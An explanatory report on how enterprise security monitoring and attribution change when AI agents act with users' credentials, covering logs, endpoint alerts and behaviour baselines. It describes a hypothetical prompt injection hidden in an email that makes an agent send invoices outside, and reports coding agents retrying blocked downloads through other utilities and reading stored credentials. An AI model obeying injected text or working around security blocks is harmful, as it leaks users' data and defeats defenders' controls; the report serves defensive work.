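# How enterprise security changes when AI agents act on behalf of users

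## What security teams analysed before agents, and what an agent changes

Enterprise security protects an organisation's computers, accounts and data from outsiders and from its own staff. Much of this work is finding out who did what. For decades, security teams began with an account name. If a file left the company under an employee's account, either the employee had taken it or somebody else had gained access to the account.

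An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions towards a goal. Companies now let agents read mail, query databases and send messages for their employees. The agents often use the employee's own credentials, in which case the account name alone no longer shows who or what acted.

### Accounts, permissions and logs

Oracle's database security guide defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, device or other entity that wants to use data or applications. Authorisation then determines what that entity may see and do. A principal is any person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Once a principal has signed in, the system normally issues it an access token, a short piece of data that lets its holder use a service with stated permissions for a limited time. In the simplest designs, the service does not check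 who holds the token, so anyone who copies it can use it.

Audit logging records the time, account and operation for each action, and usually the thing it affected. Oracle's guide treats authentication as a basis for accountability because it links an action to an identity. A complete and technically accurate log can therefore still identify the wrong party if one party signed in and another acted.

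A security operations team collects these logs and the other activity records that computers and services send it, which are together called telemetry. The team writes rules that raise alerts, dismisses the false alerts, and reconstructs what happened in the rest, largely by matching identifiers. For example, Microsoft advises analysts to take a session or token identifier from the sign-in log and search the mail logs for it to find what that session or token did in the mailbox.

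### A person behind each account

In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that greatly influenced the practice of watching accounts for odd behaviour. She assumed that someone who abuses a system will use it abnormally. The model keeps a historical profile of each subject, normally a user. Software compares every new audit record with the matching profile, reports any anomaly, and updates the profile as habits change. The model did not depend on a particular make of computer or kind of attack, and many later detection systems followed it.

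Commercial products on the same principle became a recognised market in the mid-2010s. In August 2014 the research firm Gartner published a guide to what it called user behaviour analytics. Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*, a vendor's summary of that guide, lists the targets as insider threats, targeted attacks and financial fraud, and describes the method as looking for anomalies in "patterns of human behavior". A year later the term became user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits the new term to Gartner and lists the added entities as servers, routers and other connected devices. VentureBeat's *Insider Threat Identified as a Use Case for Behavior Analytics*, a vendor's announcement, quotes Gartner as expecting market revenue to grow from under $50 million to almost $200 million by the end of 2017. Gartner's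 *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) included only vendors whose products profiled both users and other entities.

UEBA tracks entities as well as users, but it covers an agent only where the agent appears in the data as an entity. A server appears under its own name, so the product can build a baseline for it, meaning a statistical description of its usual activity. An agent that works through an employee's account has no separate entry. Its actions go into the employee's profile, where they either look like an intrusion or, after a few weeks, become part of her baseline.

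Profiling of this kind assumes that each account represents one person, that the person works at human speed, and that they intend what they do. When an account signs in from Leeds at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:30, the analyst concludes that somebody has stolen a password, because one person couldn't make the trip in that time. Four hundred downloads in a minute suggest malware or bulk theft. Intention was always hard to infer from logs, and the announcement that VentureBeat carried acknowledges that malice is "difficult to assess". But investigators could at least suppose that there was an intention to find, and they could ask the person when the logs didn't settle the question.

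### Accounts that belonged to software

The rule of one person per account had exceptions long before agents, because backup programs, payroll runs and web applications also need accounts. Security teams call an account or credential that belongs to software a non-human identity. The older and more familiar term for such an account is a service account.

These accounts had already made it harder to tell from logs who had acted. Safari Books Online's *The Challenge of Non-Database Users* describes web systems in which an application server keeps a pool of database connections open under a single user ID and assigns one to each visitor. The user column in the database's audit trail therefore doesn't identify a real user. Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments* warns that this weakens accountability. In Microsoft's logs, the user field sometimes names an application.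 Microsoft explains that "app@sharepoint" denotes a program with organisation-wide permissions in SharePoint, its file service. The user field can also name a person when a program acted. The security company Red Canary published a sample record of an application reading mail in which the user field contains a person's address, and only a separate application ID shows that a program was involved.

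Security teams could accept this because a fixed script is easy to describe. A payroll script, for example, runs from one server on the 25th of the month, makes the same queries in the same order, and writes one file. A programmer specified every step, so anyone can check what it does by reading the code. Security teams can monitor it with a single rule that raises an alert if the account does anything else, and the account has an owner they can call. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* describes application identities of this older kind as expected to have long-term stability, known ownership and a managed lifecycle. Barring a programming error, a script also does not follow instructions in its data. If an employee types "pay me twice" into the address field, the script treats it as an address and prints it on the payslip.

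### What an agent does differently

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a request and a list of tools, then outputs a tool call, which is an instruction to run a command, query a system or change something. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which selects the next call, until the agent reaches the goal or a stopping point. No one writes the sequence of calls in advance, so an analyst can't read code to find out what the agent was supposed to do next. The same request may produce different calls in a different order at different times, because the model selects differently or because a search returns different results.

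Agents also receive less precise input than ordinary programs do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, notes that in an ordinary program, a click on a button or a choice from a menu leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may get a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice with a spoken instruction, and has to infer both the task and the limits of its permission. Agents also work much faster than people. In one of South's scenarios, a marketing analyst asks an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent carries out hundreds of separate operations within seconds. An alert rule that treats machine speed as a sign of theft would flag this routine work.

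*Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says many of the difficulties with agents are ones identity managers have struggled with for decades: shared credentials, tokens that last too long, and permissions that are too broad. It recommends building on existing standards. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that the existing controls do not fit agents. They establish which program is calling, which the paper calls "necessary and not sufficient when the caller decides its own actions". For example, a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments it may make.

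The two positions conflict less than they appear to. An agent that borrows a password is an old problem with known remedies, and a company that has neglected those remedies will get into trouble with agents sooner than with people. But even with a proper identity, an agent is unpredictable in a way the payroll script is not. The NIST post itself describes agents that try several routes to a goal and use tools or data nobody expected.

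An agent can hold permissions in two ways. With what Microsoft calls autonomous access, the agent has its own identity, and administrators grant rights to that identity directly. With delegated access, the agent uses a human user's rights. An agent that checks a company's security settings every night would normally have autonomous access, and an assistant that answers an employee's mail would normally have delegated access.

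Delegated access, in the loose sense of borrowing a user's rights, can mean either delegation or impersonation, which look very different in a log. Under delegation in the strict sense, the agent acts for the user but remains identifiable as itself, while under impersonation the receiving system can identify only the user. South reported in October 2025 that services often logged an agent's calls in a way that made them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. According to the NIST post, this commonly happens when an employee runs the agent on her own machine, under her own account, for convenience. Access tokens that name both the user and the agent can make the two distinguishable, where the systems involved support them.

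The loop also has a weakness that scripts mostly lack. The model receives the user's request and the documents it fetches as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell an instruction from a sentence that merely reads like one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account or a password, and can deliver the text through an email or a shared document. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks industry what prevents such attacks and what can limit the harm after one has succeeded. The second question suggests that they do not expect prevention to be complete.

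### One request about three invoices

An invented example shows how this affects an investigation. Dana works in accounts at a company that uses Microsoft for mail, Google Drive for files and Slack for chat, and has a finance database behind a web application. One morning she types to her agent, "Find our overdue invoices and chase the three largest."

The agent queries the finance database and sorts the result by amount. It opens the contracts of the three customers in the file store to check the payment terms and find the right contact. It searches Dana's mailbox for earlier correspondence with each of them, then writes and sends three reminders. Finally, it posts a short summary in the finance team's chat channel. One sentence has led to eleven tool calls in four systems within a minute or so.

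| System | What the agent did | Actor in the log | Other trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance database | One query | The web application's shared account | None of Dana or the agent |
| File store | Opened three contracts | Dana | ID and name of the agent's application |
| Mail | Three searches, three messages sent | Dana | Agent's ID in a separate field |
| Chat | One message posted | The agent's application | None of Dana |

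The database row shows the connection-pool problem, which existed before agents. For the file store, Google's *Drive log events* lists fields for the ID and name of the application that performed an action, alongside the fields that describe the actor. Afi, a backup company whose software impersonates Google users to copy their files, tells customers that its downloads appear in the log as if the user had started them, and that the application ID distinguishes them from the user's own. An analyst who looks only at the actor column will see Dana opening three contracts and won't see that an agent was involved.

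In chat, the result depends on which type of token the developer chose. A Slack application that uses a bot token posts under its own name, while one that uses a user token posts under the person's name, and Slack treats the action as that person's (Ussery, 2026, *Bot and user tokens explained*). The table assumes a bot token, so the message clearly comes from software, but the log entry does not show who requested it. With a user token, the entry would show Dana but not the software.

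The mail row is the most informative of the four, but an analyst still has to consult other logs to interpret it. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber examined an email that an agent had sent on his behalf in May 2026, in a scenario he had set up himself. The mail log recorded his email address in the user field and the agent's identifier in another. The network address in that log belonged to Microsoft's own infrastructure, so he used the token's identifier to find the matching entry in a second log, which contained the true network address, and then a third, which contained the agent's name and permissions. Microsoft provides no explicit marker that an agent was acting for a user. Graeber inferred this from the combination of two values in the sign-in record, having already worked out what each kind of sign-in looks like.

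Marking agent activity in a separate field does not help a team whose alert rules ignore that field. Microsoft logs an agent's activity under the existing event categories for applications, services or users, and adds a property that marks it as an agent's. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that organisations' existing rules and alerts do not recognise the new values until someone updates them.

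Suppose one of the three customers had emailed Dana the week before and included a line, in white text on a white background, telling any assistant handling the account to send a full list of open invoices to an outside address. The agent finds the email while searching the correspondence, treats the line as an instruction, and sends a fourth message with the list attached. The mail log records this message like the other three, with Dana in the user field and the agent's identifier beside her name. Nobody has stolen a password, and the agent had permission to send mail, but Dana would truthfully tell an investigator that she never requested this message.

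### The five questions

The investigator has to answer five questions to explain the fourth message, and cannot safely answer any of them with the usual inference from the account name.

1. **Who asked?** Dana made the original request, but the chat and database logs do not show that, and the user field in the mail log would look the same if an intruder had typed to the agent from her account.
2. **Which agent acted?** The company may run hundreds, and if this one obeyed the hidden line, others that read the same mailbox may have done so too.
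3. **Under what authority?** The agent used Dana's rights in the mail system, the web application's in the database and its own in chat. The answer determines which credential to cancel and what else will stop working when that happens.
4. **What did it do?** Four logs each hold a fragment, and the investigator has to join them before she can say whether the list of invoices was the only thing to leave.
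5. **What content prompted it?** Here it was one sentence from Dana and then one line in a customer's email. Without the second, the fourth message looks like a mistake by the agent or a lie by Dana.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, has a similar list: who requested an action, which agent planned it, which carried it out, which tool it used, under whose authority, and which rules applied. The paper objects to log entries that record only "the agent decided X", because they don't show whether the agent was following a delegated decision or making its own. The list leaves out the text the agent had read, which matters most in a case of prompt injection and which ordinary logs seldom contain. The three records that Graeber joined identify the sender, the recipient, the token and the permissions, but have no field for the request or document that led to the message.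 Booth and colleagues do want organisations to track where user prompts and other inputs came from, and to tie each action to the agent's own identity. Their paper is a draft that NIST released for comment in February 2026, for a project still being planned.

Few companies can answer even the first question reliably. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term attribution gap for calls that pass authentication but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments. The paper concludes that, if the sample is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack the accountability that enforcement depends on. That reads too much into the figure, because a company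 that can trace its agents everywhere except in one old database also falls outside the 28%. The figure can also overstate how many organisations can trace an action to the person who requested it, because a sponsor, in Microsoft's usage, can be the user who created the agent rather than the one who typed the request.

The same five questions apply to each of the seven cases that follow: two of monitoring, two of authorisation and three incidents.

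## Endpoint alarms set off by coding agents

Coding agents write and run software on a programmer's computer. Well-known ones include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with an agent built in. These agents start other programs, install packages and read files under the programmer's account. In 2026 several security companies reported that this ordinary work was setting off alarms meant to detect intruders.

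### How endpoint detection works

Endpoint detection software runs on a laptop or server, where it watches running programs and blocks or reports suspicious acts. When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent of the second. These links form a process tree, and much of the software's evidence about a program comes from the program's line of ancestors in that tree, called its process lineage. Whether an act looks suspicious can depend on the parent. A command shell is ordinary when a programmer opens it from the desktop, but it suggests a malicious document when a PDF reader opens it.

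Agents appear in these trees like any other program. For the Red Canary post *Commanding attention*, Griggs asked Claude Code to create a file on a Linux machine and then examined the records. When the agent used its built-in file tool, its own process created the file. When it used a separate tool on the same machine, the records contained a chain from Claude Code through a launcher to the Python program that wrote the file.

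A detection rule is a standing query that the software runs against every new record, as Dhananjeyan and U explain in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Older antivirus products mainly compared files with a list of known malware. A behavioural rule describes an act, such as a program other than the browser decrypting the browser's saved passwords. It can therefore catch new malware, as well as intruders who use only the tools already on the machine. When a program matches the rule, the software either blocks the act or records the match silently. Vendors normally reserve blocking for acts with few legitimate uses, because a wrong block stops somebody's work. A silent match is a weak clue that may become useful alongside others.

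Security companies often sort rules by the tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the research organisation MITRE maintains. These tactics include credential access (stealing passwords, keys or tokens), execution (running the attacker's code), evasion (avoiding detection), and command and control (communication between a compromised machine and the attacker).

### A week of Sophos telemetry

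Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of records from the company's Windows endpoint product in June 2026. It includes only rule matches that occurred below an AI agent in the process tree. Sophos counted unique machines, so repeated matches of the same rule on one machine counted once.

Among the rules that block, credential access accounted for 56.2% of matches and execution for 28.8%. Among the silent rules, evasion accounted for 38.5% of matches, command and control for 34.0%, and execution for 11.1%, while every other tactic, including credential access, was below 10%. Part of this contrast comes from Sophos' decisions about what to block. Password theft is an obvious candidate, so the shares reflect the rule set as well as the agents' behavior.

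A single rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocking matches for credential access. It triggers when a program uses a Windows data-protection function to decrypt credentials stored by a browser. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Claude Code started a GStack skill that lets an agent operate a web browser, and a few steps further down the process tree, a Windows scripting shell decrypted data from the user's browser. Sophos considered this almost certainly benign, since the agent was automating a browser session. It also maintained that the rule fired correctly, because it is meant to stop this kind of decryption.

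In another example, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website with a Windows utility for managing certificates. Attackers often misuse this utility for downloads because it is already on the machine. Sophos' software blocked the attempt, and Codex retried a second later with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes after that, it made several more attempts with the same utility, then switched to a second Windows utility, which another rule blocked. Defenders have long treated such a switch as a sign of a live attacker, because a simple script doesn't look for another way when a command fails. An agent can also make this switch, because it receives the failure as the result of its tool call and then chooses something else to try.

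Other cases were harder to judge. On one machine, Claude Code closed the running browsers, ran a script that read their stored credentials, and issued a command to list the credentials stored by Windows. It was running with permission requests turned off. On another machine, Cursor tried to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose.

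These data show that agents in real companies trip rules meant for attackers, and which rules they trip most, but not how often. They come from one vendor's Windows customers in one week, and Sophos published shares of matches without the number of machines or agents behind them. The shares would look the same whether one agent in five had tripped a blocking rule or one in five thousand. The data also don't allow a comparison with people doing the same work. Sophos calls its data a "first-pass, short signal dump" and adds that the shift is not yet large.

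In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies. Fishbein works for Intezer, which sells software that sorts alerts automatically. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, related to AI tools. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its permission requests turned off. The noise included ransomware alarms set off at several customers by the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application. Only 0.02% of the AI-related alerts, or about 15, were real attacks. These were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none was a compromise by a company's own agent.

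Intezer has a commercial interest in finding that most alerts are noise, and its software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts before any analyst saw them. The data contain so few attacks that finding fifteen more among the alerts classed as noise would double the attack share. The growth figures also call for caution because Fishbein reports a 685% rise between February and June 2026 and elsewhere an 18-fold rise in six months, without reconciling the two.

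### CrowdStrike's figure of 2.5

Threat hunters at CrowdStrike, another endpoint security company, search customers' telemetry for intrusions. They start from detection leads, which are pieces of activity that software flags for a human or automated analyst to examine. Most leads never become incidents. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), leads triggered by AI agents are "now tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". However, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in its press release of 3 August that agent-triggered leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of human-triggered ones. CrowdStrike again compares the rates themselves on the web page for the executive summary and does not mention growth.

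The two versions can describe very different situations. Suppose people trigger 1,000 leads a day. If the figure is a ratio of daily leads, agents trigger 2,500. If it is a ratio of growth rates, leads from people might have risen 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100, while leads from agents rose 25%, from 40 to 50. Agents would then account for less than 5% of all leads.

Most of the evidence supports reading the figure as a comparison of rates. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, a news report on the findings, Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, says that agent-driven behaviours have "surged past human triggers". Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) interprets the figure the same way and dates it to the first quarter of 2026. The press release is probably a loose paraphrase. A CrowdStrike blog post is also loosely worded, referring to "2.5x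 more" leads, which literally means three and a half times as many.

CrowdStrike doesn't explain its method in the report's introduction, where the figure appears. In the methodology note on its website, it states only that the data are its own, that they run from July 2025 to June 2026, and that some statistics come from shorter periods. Neither passage explains how the company decided that an agent had triggered a lead, or whether "human-triggered" covers employees as well as intruders. They also give no count of agents or people, so the figure doesn't show that a typical agent behaves more suspiciously than a typical employee.

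The 2.5 figure and Fishbein's 0.43% are not directly comparable because the two companies have different customers and count different things. CrowdStrike counts leads, a broad early stage, and Expert Insights ties the figure to endpoints. Fishbein counted alerts of every kind that reached a security team and compared the AI-related ones with the rest.

CrowdStrike's other totals show how much a lead differs from an incident. Its threat hunters and their software handle more than 14 million leads a day, or about 5.1 billion a year, and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly 142,000 leads for each notification, but it is not a false-alarm rate, because one intrusion can produce many leads. After researchers disclosed React2Shell, a serious flaw in web software, CrowdStrike worked through more than 800 leads from more than 80 victims in four days, or about ten per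 victim. If every notification also drew on ten leads, about one lead in 14,000 would have contributed to a notification. Leads triggered by agents could therefore rise sharply without any rise in attacks.

### How benign activity lowers a rule's precision

The precision of a rule is the share of its alerts that are real attacks:

precision = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + benign alerts)

Its recall is the share of all attacks that it catches. Agents can lower precision a great deal while recall stays the same.

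Suppose a security team has a rule to detect programs that decrypt saved browser passwords. The machines it protects face ten such attacks a month, and the rule catches nine. It also raises 21 alerts a month on legitimate software, such as a program that moves passwords to a new browser. Then the company's programmers adopt coding agents, whose browser automation adds 270 benign alerts a month, while the attacks continue as before.

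| Per month | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks caught | 9 | 9 |
| Benign alerts | 21 | 291 |
| Precision | 30% | 3% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Analysts' time at ten minutes an alert | 5 hours | 50 hours |

The rule still works as intended, but an analyst who used to find an attack in roughly one of every three alerts now finds one in every 33, and will be tempted to close alerts without reading them.

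This is a form of the base-rate problem, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detection in 2000. Attacks are so rare among all the events on a network that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. According to Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Agents worsen both parts of the problem because they add benign events, and those events look more like attacks than a person's usually do. If the machines in the example produced a million events a month and the agents added another 100,000, events would increase by 10% and alerts would rise tenfold.

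Alert precision was already poor in many places. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from one security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business explanation, much like the browser automation that Sophos found.

A rule can correctly match behavior that had a harmless purpose. Whether that alert counts as a false alarm depends on what the team wants the rule to find. In one case Fishbein describes, an agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store into a temporary file to read a single token. No attacker was involved, but the file briefly exposed all the secrets. A team looking only for intruders would consider the alert a false alarm, but one that also wants to know about exposed passwords would find it useful. If such alerts count as correct, the rule's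 precision is higher than 3%.

### Three ways to adjust the rules

The quickest remedy is to exempt known agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, so that their actions raise no alerts. In the example, this removes all 270 new alerts but also stops the rule from detecting any attack that comes through an agent. If two of the nine attacks the rule catches each month ran under an agent, the exemption would raise precision from 3% to 25% and cut recall from 90% to 70%.

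Attackers have used agents in this way. Griggs describes compromises of packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in which the attackers used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. In one, they prompted the tools to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets and keys and write a list of what they found. A program exempt from every rule could have done that without setting off an alarm.

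Exemptions also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they withdrew them, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. A program with no special rights could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions that relied on a file's path just by using a suitable filename. An exemption for anything called claude.exe would have this weakness. Companies may review their own exemptions more carefully than volunteers review a public collection, but they also have more incentive to add exclusions than to remove them, because noisy rules annoy people every day and unnecessary exclusions go unnoticed.

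Tuning by parent process is narrower because the rule stays on, and the team suppresses alarms for a particular act only when a known agent is the parent and another condition is met. An article on the Sophos data in The Hacker News (2026) suggests basing that condition on the agent's process and its children, its working folder, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. Codex could then download Python from the official website without raising an alarm, while a download from an unknown site would still raise one. The article recommends this tuning for downloads and oddly formatted commands but advises against it for credentials. An agent should not get free access to stored passwords just because it runs under a trusted user.

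Lineage can also raise the priority of an alert. Elastic (2026), which sells security and search software, publishes a rule that searches the process ancestry of each endpoint alert for about two dozen named AI tools. If two different detections occur under the same agent process within nine minutes, the rule produces a critical alert. Requiring two detections filters out agents that ran one clumsy command, but a theft that trips only one detection also gets no higher priority.

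Both uses of lineage depend on recognising the agent, and a list of names will not include one that an employee wrote last week. Canale and Soulis (2026) note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a script of a few dozen lines can be an agent and has no installer for an inventory to find. To test whether behaviour alone could identify agents, they ran 12 synthetic agents and a set of harmless programs on one Windows workstation. The harmless programs included "behavioural twins", which were identical to agents except that they contacted an ordinary online service instead of a language model. Two rules that looked only at processes and connections flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, though it caught an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three.

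Even when the agent is known, some of its actions leave no trace in its process tree. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can edit files or call web services inside its own process, without starting another program. In the last of Griggs' tests, the agent's tool ran on a second machine. The agent's own machine recorded only an outgoing connection, and the new file appeared on the second machine under the tool server's process. If an agent adds a program to the startup list, the operating system becomes that program's parent after a restart, and the lineage no longer leads back to the agent. Even a complete lineage would look the same whether the agent was following its user's instructions or hidden text in a web page.

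The third approach is to alert on outcomes, whichever program causes them. Elastic recommends it in a post prompted by the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. The post names four outcomes that should raise alerts even under an approved agent:

- a web service or data-processing program starts a command shell, a downloader or a decoder
- a program collects credentials
- somebody uses those credentials, for example in an unusual sign-in or a search for further secrets
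- a newly created or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination, often after encoding data

Elastic would still let teams tune alerts for routine activity, such as repeated package installations, by process lineage. It favors detecting outcomes because it argues that rules based on a sequence of steps are easier to evade than rules based on a single durable sign. For example, an agent can easily try many routes to a password store, all of which must end with access to the passwords.

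This advice preserves recall but does little to reduce the analysts' workload. Credential access made up more than half of the blocking matches in Sophos' data, and Elastic would keep those alerts. In the worked example, all 291 benign alerts would remain.

Analysts also can't tell from an outcome what its purpose was. In a separate post, Elastic reconstructed a 23 July 2026 session on a Mac. Command shells under Claude Code logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and opened a tunnel that exposed a service on the laptop to the internet. They then installed startup entries to keep the tunnel running. The alerts fired as intended, but Elastic's researchers could not determine whether somebody was managing a private dashboard remotely with an agent's help or something worse was happening. They advised analysts to record both readings. Several weeks of the agent's usual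 activity might have helped, but an alert doesn't contain that history. On the same Mac, a command that printed Claude Code's own login token from the password store turned out to be documented behaviour of the product.

Outcome rules may also depend on names. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is a high-severity rule about an outcome, but it applies only to processes on a list of AI tools, so detecting an unlisted agent's access requires a more general rule. Some harm also produces no suspicious outcome on the endpoint. Dana's agent, for example, emailed the list of invoices to a stranger through a mail service it had permission to use. Fishbein similarly says that company data can leave through the permissions employees grant to outside AI services, almost unseen by endpoint tools.

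Elastic's combination of tuning and outcome alerts seems the most defensible of these options, provided that the company also keeps agents from triggering so many credential alerts in the first place. Administrators can disable the Claude Code setting that turns off permission requests, as The Hacker News recommends. Fishbein suggests isolating agents from the user's passwords by running them in a container or virtual machine. An agent isolated this way can't decrypt the passwords in the user's everyday browser, and its activity is easier to tell apart from the user's own. However, it also loses the signed-in browser session that made the GStack skill useful.

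### The five questions on an endpoint

In the browser credentials case, the endpoint records show clearly what the agent did, because they contain the command and every process above it. They also identify the agent as Claude Code, as long as the process lineage is intact. The agent acted under the authority of the programmer's own Windows session. The data-protection function decrypted data for the signed-in user and did not distinguish that user from an agent working in the same session.

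The process tree does not show who asked for the action or what content prompted it. Griggs found a partial remedy in files that some agents keep on the machine. Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI both store users' typed prompts with timestamps. A security team can collect these files and check whether the programmer had asked for anything involving a browser. If not, the instruction may have come from a web page or package that the agent read, which the prompt history would not include.

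## Building a record of normal behaviour for agents

Behaviour analytics compares an account's activity with its own past, whereas endpoint rules check single acts, so it might distinguish an agent doing its usual work from one that has started doing something else. Exabeam, a security analytics company, has extended user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to AI agents in a product it has sold since September 2025, and it calls the method agent behaviour analytics. Securonix and other vendors have followed. In SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026), Exabeam's product chief claims the company was the first to do this.

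### How the software builds a baseline

The vendor first chooses features, the measurable properties of activity that the software will track. A feature can be a count, such as records read per day, or a pairing, such as an account and a database it has used. Exabeam's features for agents include the number of requests, the amount of text the model processes and the tools it calls.

The software then observes the agents' activity to build a baseline. According to Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, most baselines take about 14 days of activity. Some rules need 7 or 28 days, and others need no history. A rule that depends on the baseline raises no alerts until its period is over.

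From these observations the software estimates the usual range. For a pairing, it can simply keep a list of the pairs it has seen. For a count, the simplest estimate uses the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day lies from the mean. Each new day then gets a score:

score = (today's count − mean) ÷ standard deviation

If the counts follow a bell curve, a score above 3 occurs by chance about once in 740 days.

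Finally, the software combines scores, because one odd reading rarely justifies an investigation. Exabeam opens a case when several detections fall within a set time and together exceed a risk threshold, but its white paper gives no formula. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, published one and tested it on a simulated company:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the new signal)

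Three signals with a weight of 0.35 each, arriving close together, raise an account's risk to 0.35, then 0.58, then 0.73, which is above the software's alert threshold of 0.7. Risk halves every six hours, so the same three signals spread over a week would not trigger an alert. Signals from rules that fire often also count for less. In the version Canale recommends, a signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day and 0.09 if it fires 90 times.

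In the simulation, baselines alone found 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, they found 7%. Under the same limit, combining signals by adding up their scores found 2% of attacks, the formula without the discount for noisy rules found 10%, and the formula with the discount found 49%. The simulated company had employees and service accounts but no AI agents as such, so these figures show how the method works under good conditions but don't measure how well it works on agents.

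### Features for people and features for agents

Hours, location and workload are useful features for employees because they change slowly. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an Exabeam security executive argues that they work poorly for agents. An agent may work around the clock, so activity at 3 a.m. means little, and high volume and speed are also normal. Location is a poor feature because many agents run in a provider's data centre and show the provider's network address, as in the mail log that Graeber examined. A jump from Leeds to Singapore may only mean that the provider moved the work.

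Time of day can still be useful within one agent's own baseline. An agent that reconciles accounts at 2 a.m. every night has a regular schedule. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at Securonix, lists unusual operating times among the warning signs for agents. In Canale's simulation, volume baselines that did not account for time of day raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 suspicious bursts of data replication.

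Both vendors put more weight on which tools and data an agent uses. Hunt describes an agent that reads a few internal documents and writes summaries for one team. If it starts opening unfamiliar repositories or calling tools it rarely uses, an analyst should be able to see the change even though the agent's permissions allow every step. Similarly, a finance agent that opens the HR system is worth checking, because its work is in the accounting system.

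A record of normal behaviour can also include the order in which an agent calls its tools. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built from traces, which are ordered records of these calls. The detector sorts tools into levels according to which ones normally follow which. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each action normally occurs. A hospital triage agent, for instance, normally refers patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new trace if its calls come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the content is wrong, such as a referral to the ear, nose and throat clinic for foot pain.

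The last replacement feature is the person who made the request. If an agent that normally serves six people in finance suddenly takes a request from a contractor, counting records would not reveal the change. This feature is difficult to collect, and Exabeam is still exploring how to import records from identity systems that link each agent to the people who created or invoked it.

### A theft of 200 records

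Suppose Dana, the accounts employee whose agent chased three invoices, reads about 40 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. Her company raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, or 70 records. One Monday she asks an agent to review customer accounts, and it reads 4,000 records under her account. With the 40 she reads herself, the day's total is 4,040, which is 400 standard deviations above the mean. This raises an alert, but it is a false alarm because Dana asked for the review.

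If the software keeps adding new days to the baseline, these alarms soon stop. After two weeks in which the agent worked on seven days, the baseline has seven days near 40 records and seven near 4,040. The mean is now 2,040 and the standard deviation about 2,000, so an alert requires more than 8,040 records. If an intruder then signs in as Dana and copies 200 records on a day when the agent is idle, the account shows 240, far below its new mean, and nobody gets an alert. Before Dana used an agent, the same theft would have scored 20.

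| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Activity | Count | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's account, before the agent | 40 | 10 | Agent's first day | 4,040 | 400 | False alarm |
| Dana's account, mixed | 2,040 | 2,000 | Intruder takes 200 as Dana | 240 | −0.9 | Missed |
| Dana only | 40 | 10 | Intruder takes 200 as Dana | 240 | 20 | Caught |
| Agent only | 4,000 | 400 | Agent takes 200 extra | 4,200 | 0.5 | Missed |
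| Agent only, bank details | 5 | 2 | Agent takes 200 extra | 205 | 100 | Caught |

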